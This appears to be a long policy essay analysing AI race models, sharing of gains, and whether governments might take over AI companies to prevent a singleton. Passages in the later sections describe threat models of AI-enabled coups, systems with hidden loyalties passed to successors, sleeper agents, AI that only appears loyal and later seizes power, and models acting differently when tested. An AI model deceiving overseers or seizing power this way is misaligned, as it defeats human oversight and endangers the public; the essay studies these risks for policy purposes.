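| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is always safest when no team knows where it stands. A team that cuts precautions a little without this knowledge only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it makes its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind can win the race with the same small cut.

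More knowledge sometimes lowers the risk, though. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability, and a 67 per cent risk when both know everything. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states that trade safety against performance in a race for a dangerous military technology. They found that information about rivals has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, which fits the formula above, since the leader has room for precautions when the gap is wide and almost none when it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A race for a singleton might be an extreme case of this.

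Governments also cannot negotiate while remaining ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to Fudenberg and Koh a more recent two-firm model in which hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace.

Adding teams increases the risk both when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. According to the paper, the most practical way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

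This gives governments a possible safety argument for taking control at home. If two governments merged five companies into two national projects, and all the teams knew one another's capabilities, the risk at an enmity of 1 would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. But governments may resent losing to one another more than companies do. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 per cent risk, so replacing them with two national projects with an enmity of 1 would lower the risk only to 42 per cent.

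### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. It excludes enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a catastrophe to a rival's triumph. It also assumes that the teams immediately settle on choices that none wants to change alone, whereas real governments could sabotage one another, change their leaders or agree to stop. The model gives no prize for coming second, so it describes a race for complete dominance better than one for ordinary economic advantage.

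A lagging state may also be more cautious than the model implies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak follower, or one whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology.

Enmity also combines separate judgements of how bad losing would be and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a government gives its own success a value of 100, a rival's success 40, and a catastrophe 0. The difference between winning and losing is 60, and the difference between winning and catastrophe is 100, so its enmity is 60/100, or 0.6. If it then lowers the value of a catastrophe to −200, its enmity falls to 60/300, or 0.2, even though it likes its rival no better. A lead of 0.2 would now allow the leader complete safety, when before it allowed only a third of that.

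Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use separate variables for these judgements in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states. One is the winner's advantage over a safe loser. Another is the harm from losing control of the system, which can exceed the whole value of winning. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less governments have to fear catastrophe for a mutual pause to be stable. They present the great harm of a catastrophe as an addition to earlier work, though in the 2013 model any enmity below 1 already makes a catastrophe worse than losing.

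Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain governments that still distrust each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Racing is stable when the hazard is low, a slower pace is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. But this fear will not restrain leaders who think loss of control is unlikely, however terrible they think it would be.

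Who wins also matters less when makers are less likely to control their systems. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of obeying its makers, even at an enmity of 1 a government gains only 0.1 by having its own system come first instead of an equally unsafe foreign one. If the chance is 90 per cent, the government gains 0.9. A government therefore has the strongest reason to fear a rival's singleton when it expects AI systems to be both powerful and obedient to their makers.

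### What could lower enmity

Tomasik notes that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. The model doesn't require complete indifference, because the leader can take full safety precautions once enmity is no greater than its lead. But if the lead is only 0.05, enmity has to fall to 0.05, so two evenly matched states would need to trust each other almost completely.

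A democracy would probably fear another democracy's singleton less than a dictatorship's, since its citizens could expect to keep more of their laws and freedoms. But countries that share an ideology can still be enemies. The Soviet Union and China were both communist when their troops fought on their border in 1969. How a government treats its own citizens is also an imperfect guide to how it would treat foreigners. Britain and France were democracies when they ruled large empires in which most people had no vote.

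Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust between nations, sharing technologies and discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In their model, however, sharing discoveries lets the follower catch up, which makes the leader's system less safe unless enmity also falls. If sharing reduces the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity has to halve to keep the leader's system as safe as before. A full merger avoids this problem because no rivals remain.

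Values might also converge. Bostrom suggests that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals, those cultures and their common values would together form a singleton, without any conquest. Some writers hope that a superintelligence would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. But, as Rendall and colleagues point out, philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and a system that recognised moral truths might still not act on them. Convergence would also have to be predictable to prevent a race, and a government that thought its rival might share its values in a century would still fear losing to it before then.

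Tomasik discusses coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a system act, roughly, on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Tomasik presumes that a pure version would eventually take Chinese values into account even if it started with only Americans, because the people it modelled would become more enlightened. He thinks this is less likely under a cruder procedure, such as counting people's existing preferences. He also expects that in a cold war, many Americans would be outraged at the idea of including the Chinese.

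Including Chinese people from the start would be a good test of American officials' sincerity. If those officials really believed that the system would end up respecting Chinese values anyway, they would lose nothing by agreeing. A refusal would give Chinese officials good reason to doubt that their values would ever count.

Governments could instead build a system to serve several countries. It might answer to a council of their representatives, or only protect each country's borders and institutions. The countries would still have to agree on what it should do when their interests conflicted. If every member had a veto, the system would usually preserve existing arrangements, which suits countries that are already rich and secure. Majority rule would leave the minority under a singleton controlled by others. Rendall and his co-authors expect leaders to demand systems that serve their own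 interests rather than humanity's, so a joint system would need support from leaders who would have to give up exclusive control.

### Why sharing could be cheap

A state might be much less worried about losing if the winner shared the gains. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that sharing becomes easier when AI makes the world enormously richer, because most people value each extra unit of wealth less than the one before. They compare sharing to insurance, because as long as nobody knows who will win, nearly everyone would benefit from a scheme that gave each participant part of the proceeds.

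For example, suppose the winner of a race would control 1,000 times the resources that a state has today, and that the state values any outcome at the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which its resources grow. Keeping what it has is worth 0, a guaranteed tenth of the new total is worth log 100, or 2, and the whole total is worth log 1,000, or 3. A 60 per cent chance of winning everything, and otherwise keeping what it has, is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. The state should therefore prefer the guaranteed tenth, or any guaranteed share above about 6.3 per cent, to the gamble.

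A state that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would gamble instead, because a sure tenth would be worth 100 times what it has now and the gamble 600 times. A state with logarithmic values would also gamble if it thought its chance of winning was above two-thirds. Governments would therefore do best to agree on sharing early, before one of them becomes confident that it will win.

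On the same numbers, sharing could make a race less dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would leave a state with a thousandth of its present resources, which is worth −3. If the loser of the race keeps only what it already has, enmity is (3 − 0)/(3 + 3), or 0.5. If the winner gives the loser a tenth of the new total, the winner keeps nine-tenths, worth about 2.95, and enmity falls to about 0.16. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of catastrophe then falls from 60 per cent to zero.

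*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to examine a promise to share gains. For two teams, its formula for the average payoff is expected safety multiplied by (1 − e/2), where e is enmity. Lower enmity helps each team because the winner takes more precautions and losing is less bad. With μ = 2 and known capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles a team's expected payoff from about 0.29 to 0.58.

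Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also consider how little the winner would need to give for everyone to live well. In one of their examples, a state becomes so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1 per cent of its national output. Whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. In another example, 5 per cent of world output pays for a basic income of $40,000 for every person, plus healthcare and other services. They calculate that this would require a world economy roughly 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, or about six doublings.

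They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It could come about either because many actors with different values each keep some influence over the future, or because one dominant actor happens to be slightly generous. A frightened government would find the first possibility much more reassuring, since it would not depend on the winner's character.

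### Why a rival might still be afraid

Some things states want do not become more plentiful as the world gets richer. Only one country can be the most powerful, for example. A government that cares only about its share of world power will choose a 60 per cent chance of having all of it over a guaranteed tenth, because it values the gamble at 0.6 and the guarantee at 0.1. Security is also partly relative, since a country could become 100 times richer and still be helpless against a neighbour that had become 900 times richer.

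Bostrom and colleagues think that ordinary people get diminishing returns from power as well as wealth. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. This suggests that firm guarantees of independence could satisfy a state that mainly wants to run its own affairs. The reasoning applies less well to leaders who want to be remembered for making their country supreme, and political careers may favour people with that ambition.

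Generosity also does not settle conflicts over values, even when a singleton can easily afford it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn limit their argument to values that face little direct opposition and go unmet mainly because they cost too much. Feeding the poor is an example. But a government that bans opposition parties does so because it considers them a threat, and it would still do so if it were a thousand times richer. The Chinese Communist Party could expect a generous American singleton to make Chinese people rich, but not necessarily to let the party stay in power. Americans could likewise worry that a Chinese singleton would not let them keep their elections. Both governments may care more about the survival of their political systems than about any amount of wealth.

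The winner might also break its promises. States keep many agreements because others can retaliate if they don't, but a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy. The other parties would have no court or army to appeal to. The singleton might keep its word anyway, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so, but its successors might have different priorities. Giving other countries actual control over part of the system in advance could remove some of the risk, because they would not have to rely on a later gift. AI might also help states make commitments they could not break, as Rendall and colleagues mention. One example would be a system that enforced an agreement even against its own makers.

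Such a system would reassure rivals only if they could check what it was going to do, and at present they can't. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training AI systems, rewards a system for doing what its trainers want. As Rendall and his co-authors explain, many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so good behaviour in training does not reveal why the system behaves well. Leading systems can also often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result.

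A foreign inspector would have an even harder job than the developers. Besides testing the system, the inspector would have to make sure that it was the one the government planned to use and that nobody would retrain it after the inspection. A government could intend to serve everyone and still be unable to prove it. A rival would then have to act on its general opinion of that government, which may come from decades of disputes unrelated to AI.

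### Allies and middle powers

Most states could not realistically build a singleton, so they can only judge one led by somebody else. They would still share the danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would be exposed to the risks of creating superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to some of the benefits if it goes well. A leading state could ignore this moral claim, but might find it useful to accept if it wanted other countries to cooperate.

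An ally's interests also differ from the leader's. Suppose an ally values a safe singleton under its friend at 0.7, one under its friend's rival at 0.4, and a catastrophe at 0. If the friend races with a safety level of 0.4, its victory is worth 0.28 to the ally, while victory for the rival at a safety level of 0.8 is worth 0.32. The ally would be better off if the more careful rival won, even though it much prefers its friend. Allies may care more about caution than the two main competitors do, because they do not get the extra benefit of being in charge.

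They would also have to think much further ahead than in an ordinary alliance, because they might never be able to leave a permanent singleton. Trusting the present government would not be enough, since control could later pass to a different party or a small group within the country.

Allies have the most influence before a singleton forms. A leading state may need their factories, engineers, military bases or diplomatic support, but a singleton would need none of these. In return for help now, allies could ask for a share of ownership or a vote over how the system is used. Even this might not protect them if the leader had what Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the weaker party had a qualified AI adviser of its own.

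A middle power that could not get acceptable terms might instead help the country in second place. States have often supported a weaker power to stop a stronger one from dominating them. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, warns of a possible war between those who have a working AI singleton and those trying to develop one. A middle power that had helped the second-place country could be drawn into that war. Such help could also make the race more dangerous by reducing the leader's advantage. In the 2013 model, with enmity at 0.5, cutting that advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the risk of catastrophe from 60 to 80 per cent.

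## Who would hold control: a company, the government or a faction within it

A government that feared a foreign singleton would also have some reason to fear one controlled by a domestic company. Officials would probably find the company less frightening, because its leaders live under the same laws and may want the country to do well. But a company that could prevent any threat to its supremacy could also ignore its regulators. Other people in the country might fear the government more than the company. If a president took over the company's systems to remove that danger, legislators and voters could be left at the president's mercy.

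### Why a government might fear its own company

Christiano expects that a government would confiscate the assets of a company that became too powerful, but it could do so only if it could make the company obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a company's leaders might escape that control with the help of AI systems far more capable than today's. These systems would surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also operate robots. Forethought estimates that a company might be able to run one to ten billion copies by 2030 if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. Because the copies would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as people do, they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers.

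A chief executive could use this workforce to build systems that are secretly loyal to him. He would first replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He would then tell those systems to hide the same loyalty in their successors, which would pass it on. Eventually the army might buy robots that later generations of these systems had designed, test them carefully and find nothing wrong. Few humans would have taken part, so hardly anyone could report it.

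Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought considers today's sleeper agents basic and easy to detect, and thinks it would currently be very difficult to insert one into a prominent system unnoticed. Detection should also improve, but inspectors might have weaker AI systems than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

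The company might also hack the army's robots, or secretly build a force of its own. It wouldn't have to defeat all the country's armed forces, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect states from one another, but they would be little help against a company at home, because no government can credibly threaten to destroy its own cities. A company could therefore be much closer to dominating its own country than to dominating the world. Forethought adds that if rapid progress had already put that country far ahead of all others, whoever seized it might go on to control the rest of the world.

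OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledges part of this danger. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes him as saying that one country or one lab could end up with too much power.

A government may also distrust these companies for more ordinary reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Officials could share that doubt without believing that any company could ever overthrow them.

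### Why citizens might fear the government

Forethought also worries about heads of state and military officers. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated ministries would not have to worry about such refusals. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could later replace even the supporters who helped him take power.

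AI systems would not automatically obey one person, and Forethought expects pressure to make them follow the law. But the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and could reasonably ask that military systems obey his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under threat from a foreign rival quickly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority when his orders conflict with the law, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Writing a better rule is difficult, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law requires.

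A government that takes over AI development might not end up controlling it. Forethought imagines a US government project in 2030 that combines all frontier AI development under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design. The armed forces then buy drones and tanks built on this technology. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. The government owned the project throughout, but it had no other AI developers capable of checking the director's work.

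AI systems that only appeared loyal could deceive the leader of such a coup too. They might help him seize power and later take it for themselves. The danger of a coup therefore remains even if AI is hard to control, although people are less likely to attempt one with obviously disobedient systems.

Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants AI developers to look for secret loyalties and share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought thinks some would be hard for one person to undo, and that many leaders would never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. It argues that even powerful people should support the safeguards as long as they don't know who would win without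 them. This argument, like the case for sharing wealth, is strongest before anyone becomes confident of winning.

### When a takeover would pay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to take over a company that is racing a foreign rival. Left alone, the company would win with probability p. A takeover would lower the home side's chance of winning by d and raise the rival's by the same amount, perhaps because some of the best researchers would leave. The government values its own control at 1 and loss of control at 0. It values the company's control at 1 − f and the rival's at 1 − r, so f and r are how much worse each would be for the government than its own control.

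Without a takeover, the home side's chance of winning is worth p(1 − f) to the government. After a takeover, that chance falls to p − d but has its full value, and the rival's extra chance is worth d(1 − r). Everything else is the same in both cases. The takeover is therefore worthwhile if

p − d + d(1 − r) > p(1 − f), which simplifies to pf > dr.

With p = 0.5, d = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the takeover makes sense if f exceeds 0.09. It lowers the home side's chance of winning by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, so the government must think the company's victory would be more than a tenth as bad as the rival's. If d is 0.2, the chance falls by two-fifths, to 0.3, and f must exceed 0.36, which means the company's victory must be more than two-fifths as bad.

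Fear of the rival supports a takeover only if the takeover improves the odds against the rival, and is a reason to leave the company alone if the takeover worsens them. With d at 0.2, reducing r from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for f from 0.36 to 0.2, so a government that feared the rival less would be more willing to seize the company. If the takeover raised the home side's chances, d would be negative, and the government should take over even a company it trusted completely.

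This fits the argument David Chalmers heard at West Point against banning advanced AI. It also gives a government that fears a foreign singleton a reason to help private companies. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman describes the second Trump administration as using light regulation to ensure that privately owned American firms build the most powerful systems.

The rule gives a different result for rulers who care mainly about staying in office. Such a ruler might consider a domestic company's victory as bad as a foreign one, because either would remove him. If f and r are both 0.9, a takeover is worthwhile for him whenever it leaves the home side any chance of winning. He would accept a takeover that cut that chance from 50 to 5 per cent, even if most of his citizens would much prefer their own company to a foreign government. Dictators may be more likely to think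 this way, since elected leaders expect to leave office eventually.

A takeover could also change the risk of losing control. If it raises that risk by a further c and lowers the home side's chance of success by the same amount, the condition becomes pf > dr + c. With the original numbers and c at 0.05, the threshold for f rises from 0.09 to 0.19. If state control instead lowered the risk by 0.05, the takeover would be worthwhile even if f were zero. A government might therefore take over a company because it thought the company was careless, even if it didn't fear that the company wanted to rule anyone.

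Governments would have to guess all these numbers, but they could choose when to act. Waiting would give officials time to learn how powerful the company's systems were and whether its leaders could be trusted, but it would also give a disloyal company time to prepare. A government that waited for clear evidence that the systems had secret loyalties might find that its own army already depended on them.

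### One project or several

Much of the disagreement about takeovers is over whether they would help or hurt a country's chances against its rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a closely related proposal to combine Western AI development into a single project. A takeover would not require a merger, since a government could own several companies and let them keep competing. But a government that wanted to move faster than China would be tempted to pool all their chips and researchers.

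Pooling the chips would speed up the work. In the race model, a larger lead also lets the leader take more precautions. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if the lead grew, politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it hard to justify a pause for safety.

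The effect on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and it would probably get the best protection the US government could provide. It would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks the government could secure several companies, either by protecting them itself or by imposing strict standards, though it admits it has no special expertise in this.

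Forethought's best guess is that a merger would not make the United States significantly more likely to win, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the technology. If this is right, d is close to zero for a merger, and fear of China gives little reason for or against it. The decision would then depend mostly on whether people feared the companies or the government more.

On that question, Forethought leans against merging AI companies into a single project. AI companies have the expertise to notice when a competitor is doing something dangerous, and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project would have less reason to sell anything, and would work more closely with the president. Its founders could try to solve these problems by limiting it to basic training and safety tests,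 and having private companies adapt and sell the results. But a monopoly could drop that limit whenever it had enough power, whereas a company that stops selling its best systems loses customers to its competitors.

One argument for a single project is that each additional project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its system, five projects would create a risk of about 23 per cent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because companies use similar methods and could learn from one another's accidents. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and says a higher estimate might change its conclusion. It describes its analysis as a rough research note and is more confident that the answer is unclear than that a merger would be bad.

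Forethought also argues that a single project isn't inevitable. Higher costs will probably reduce the number of competitors, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Regulators could keep the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.) That might make a company's dominance less likely without giving the government control of its systems, but it would also make advanced models easier for a foreign rival to get.

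Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an AGI project run by several governments, which might make it harder for any one country's leader to take control. Forethought does not plan to continue the line of research behind most of the series.

### A divided state

So far the government has been a single actor that puts full value on its own control. A legislator might see things differently, since a takeover would give the company's systems to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the agencies under them. Suppose the legislator values control by the executive at 1 − g. The takeover is then worthwhile for the legislator if

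(p − d)(1 − g) + d(1 − r) > p(1 − f), which simplifies to p(f − g) > d(r − g).

With p at 0.5 and r at 0.9, the company has to be at least this frightening before a takeover pays:

| How much the legislator fears the executive (g) | Takeover lowers the home side's chance by 0.05 | Takeover lowers it by 0.2 | Takeover raises it by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | f above 0.09 | f above 0.36 | Any f |
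| 0.2 | f above 0.27 | f above 0.48 | f above 0.13 |
| 0.5 | f above 0.54 | f above 0.66 | f above 0.46 |

A legislator who fears control by the executive as much as control by the company, but fears the rival more, will oppose any executive takeover that helps the rival. The takeover would make the rival's control more likely without putting the technology in hands the legislator trusts more. Suppose the legislator rates the harm of company control (f) and of executive control (g) at 0.2 each, and the takeover lowers the home side's chance of winning by 0.05. The legislator votes against it, while the president, who puts g at zero, wants to go ahead.

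Someone who fears the executive more than the company would support a takeover only if it greatly improved the home side's chance of winning. If g is 0.5 and f is 0.3, the takeover has to raise that chance from 50 to more than 75 per cent. Few takeovers are likely to do that. Someone who thought the executive as bad as the foreign rival would disregard the chance of winning and support a takeover only if they thought the company worse than both.

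Political support for a takeover could therefore depend on safeguards. If independent inspectors and a veto for the legislature reduced g from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold in the first column would fall from 0.54 to 0.27. A president who wanted the legislature's approval would have reason to offer such limits. But the legislature would have to believe the offer, and it might have no way to enforce the limits once the executive controlled the country's most powerful systems.

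The same disagreements can arise within the executive. Generals might prefer a project under military command to one run by the president's staff, and an intelligence agency might trust neither. A minister who expected to lose influence might quietly help the company resist. Predicting a takeover from the interests of "the state" is therefore risky, especially in a democracy where courts, legislators and agencies can all delay it. A takeover is easier to predict where one leader or party can act without them, or where an emergency persuades them all that the company or the foreign rival is the greater danger.

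### The argument over public ownership

People who want the government to own AI companies often have reasons unrelated to singletons. The journalist Spencer Ackerman comes closest to an argument from dominance. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and says its ownership is a question of sovereignty. He wants the US government to seize the companies without paying for them.

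Ackerman fears that American businessmen, rather than a foreign power, will rule Americans. He also mentions lost jobs, a possible financial bubble, and an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He leaves open whether the companies are building a machine that could cause human extinction or merely committing fraud. If they are committing fraud, they are unlikely to dominate anyone, though the public might still want to punish them. Confiscation would protect people from the oligarchs but not from a president who then controlled the same systems.

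The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders assume nearly the opposite about how strong these companies are. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalizing the companies if they fail financially. They describe the leading models as close to interchangeable, with Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind. A company in that position is far from a decisive strategic advantage. They want to save useful research that private investors may not find profitable, and they dismiss the aim of replacing humans with AGI as fanciful and antisocial.

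They would split each company in two. Its research would go to something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, while local or regional public bodies would run the data centres as utilities, like water and electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. The proposal depends on the companies failing, and they had not failed a few weeks later, when Karpf wrote that Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row. If they did fail, the government could acquire them cheaply and with little resistance, but it would also have less reason to fear them.

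Others want the public to share in the profits or have some say in how the companies behave. The American senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own a half share in the large AI companies. President Trump also appears open to partial public ownership, and speaks of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A half share could bring in a lot of money without giving officials any say over what an AI system does, so neither position is good evidence of fear of a singleton.

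In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim worries more about private power. He compares today's technology executives to Henry Ford, who tried in 1921 to buy government factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, and lease the dam there. Congress refused, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that expanded government control of hydroelectric power. Kim also mentions golden shares, which would let governments veto company decisions that threaten public safety. The comparison with Ford is imperfect because Congress only had to decline to sell public property, not seize a private company.

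In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all such plans, including equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as full ownership, because he thinks officials would end up choosing which firms and technical methods to support. He believes markets reveal what works because many firms can try different things and fail. He also expects state control to harm free speech and make the country less competitive, and would address particular problems through broad taxes or general regulations. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) makes a related criticism of governments that put military control of AI ahead of human welfare.

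Thierer argues mostly from innovation and freedom, but both matter to the takeover rule. State control raises d if it slows American companies, and raises g if it threatens citizens' liberties. His argument from competition would be much weaker if one company were about to gain an unbeatable lead. There would then be no market through which to discover anything, and general regulations would work only if the company still had to obey them. Supporters of state ownership would have to show that such a lead was likely and that the government would use the technology better.

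Some AI executives have been open to state control. Futurism quotes Altman as saying in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he did not know, and that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The quoted remarks give no reason, so it is unclear whether he was thinking of dominance, safety or money. In the same article, Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, warns that technology companies will provoke nationalisation if they take away white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military. His prediction depends only on anger among voters and the military, so it would hold even if no company could ever rule the world.

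By the end of the year, Altman was emphasising competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they preferred a competitive industry to a race with a single winner. Their argument is based on the danger of one actor becoming dominant, so it applies to a state monopoly as well as a private one. It also suits OpenAI, which would presumably lose its independence in a government project.

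Amodei would give the government more power over companies but leave them privately owned. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts his proposal with OpenAI's, which relies on agreement among the laboratories and gives governments no specific role. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

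Such a law could remove the reason for a takeover by making a company's dominance less likely or less harmful. In the example where the home side loses 0.2 from a takeover, the government has no reason to seize the company if regulation keeps f below 0.36. But a waiting period at home would give a foreign rival time to catch up unless the rival accepted a similar one. The law, like a takeover, would also have to take effect before any company was powerful enough to defy it.

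## Forms of state control and what each achieves

A government could gain some control over an AI company through a law that let officials block a dangerous model, and buying the company would give it more. Under soft nationalisation, which falls between the two, the state gains increasing control over companies that stay privately owned. A government that fears a singleton has three separate aims: to keep a rival from stealing the system, to keep the company from using it to gain power for itself, and to be able to direct it. The table lists the main forms of control, roughly ordered by how much the state decides.

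| Form of control | Stops theft by a rival? | Stops the company from using the system for itself? | Gives the state command of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and testing | No | Only by warning officials | No |
| Security rules | Makes theft harder | No | No |
| Procurement and compelled priority | No | No | Only of what it buys |
| Equity stakes and board seats | No | Only with enough votes | Only with a majority |
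| Veto on training or release | No | Yes, if it covers internal use | It can stop the system but not direct it |
| Public-private project | Yes, if the project is secure | Depends on the chain of command | Partly |
| Full ownership | Only with good security | Yes | On paper |

### From testing to ownership

Monitoring lets officials see what a company has built, which they need to know before they can use stronger powers sensibly. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the US government 30 days of access to new models before release. This would not cover a company that released nothing. In Forethought's coup scenario, the chief executive builds systems secretly loyal to him inside the company, so a test before release would come too late.

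A permanent inspector, like those at American nuclear plants, would have a better chance of noticing. California may try something similar. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes state proposals from November 2026 that include independent monitors for AI companies. Monitors would need to speak to researchers directly, because some companies reportedly use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Dozens of people in government and the companies complained of this to Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), their study of a possible government project.

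Security rules are meant to prevent theft. Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though much of their evidence comes from anonymous sources that readers cannot check. They would require isolated networks, guarded buildings and close monitoring of staff, including their personal phones. Locking up a model's weights would not be enough. Researchers told them that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A thief with such an idea might need only $1 billion to train a model that would otherwise cost $10 billion.

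These rules do little to restrain the company, because its leaders are among the people allowed access. The rules could even make a domestic coup easier, since fewer people would know what the system was doing and those who did would find it harder to warn outsiders.

Procurement lets the state use a system on terms the seller may help set. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A contract could put a copy of the model on government computers, but the company would keep its own copies and would build the next version. Compelled priority, an order to serve the government before other customers, has the same limit. It could give the army first use of a data centre without affecting what the company did with the rest of its machines.

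An equity stake need not give the state any control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Kalash wants any public stake to be passive and held by a separate fund with few or no voting rights, so that ministers cannot interfere with what AI systems say. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $65 billion, but on Kalash's terms it would not let officials stop a training run. Kalash also warns that a government might regulate a company less strictly if it owned part of it.

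Officials with a seat on the board would see the company's plans and have one vote. With a majority of seats, they could dismiss the chief executive, but he might ignore the dismissal if his AI systems obeyed only him. Leopold Aschenbrenner notes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

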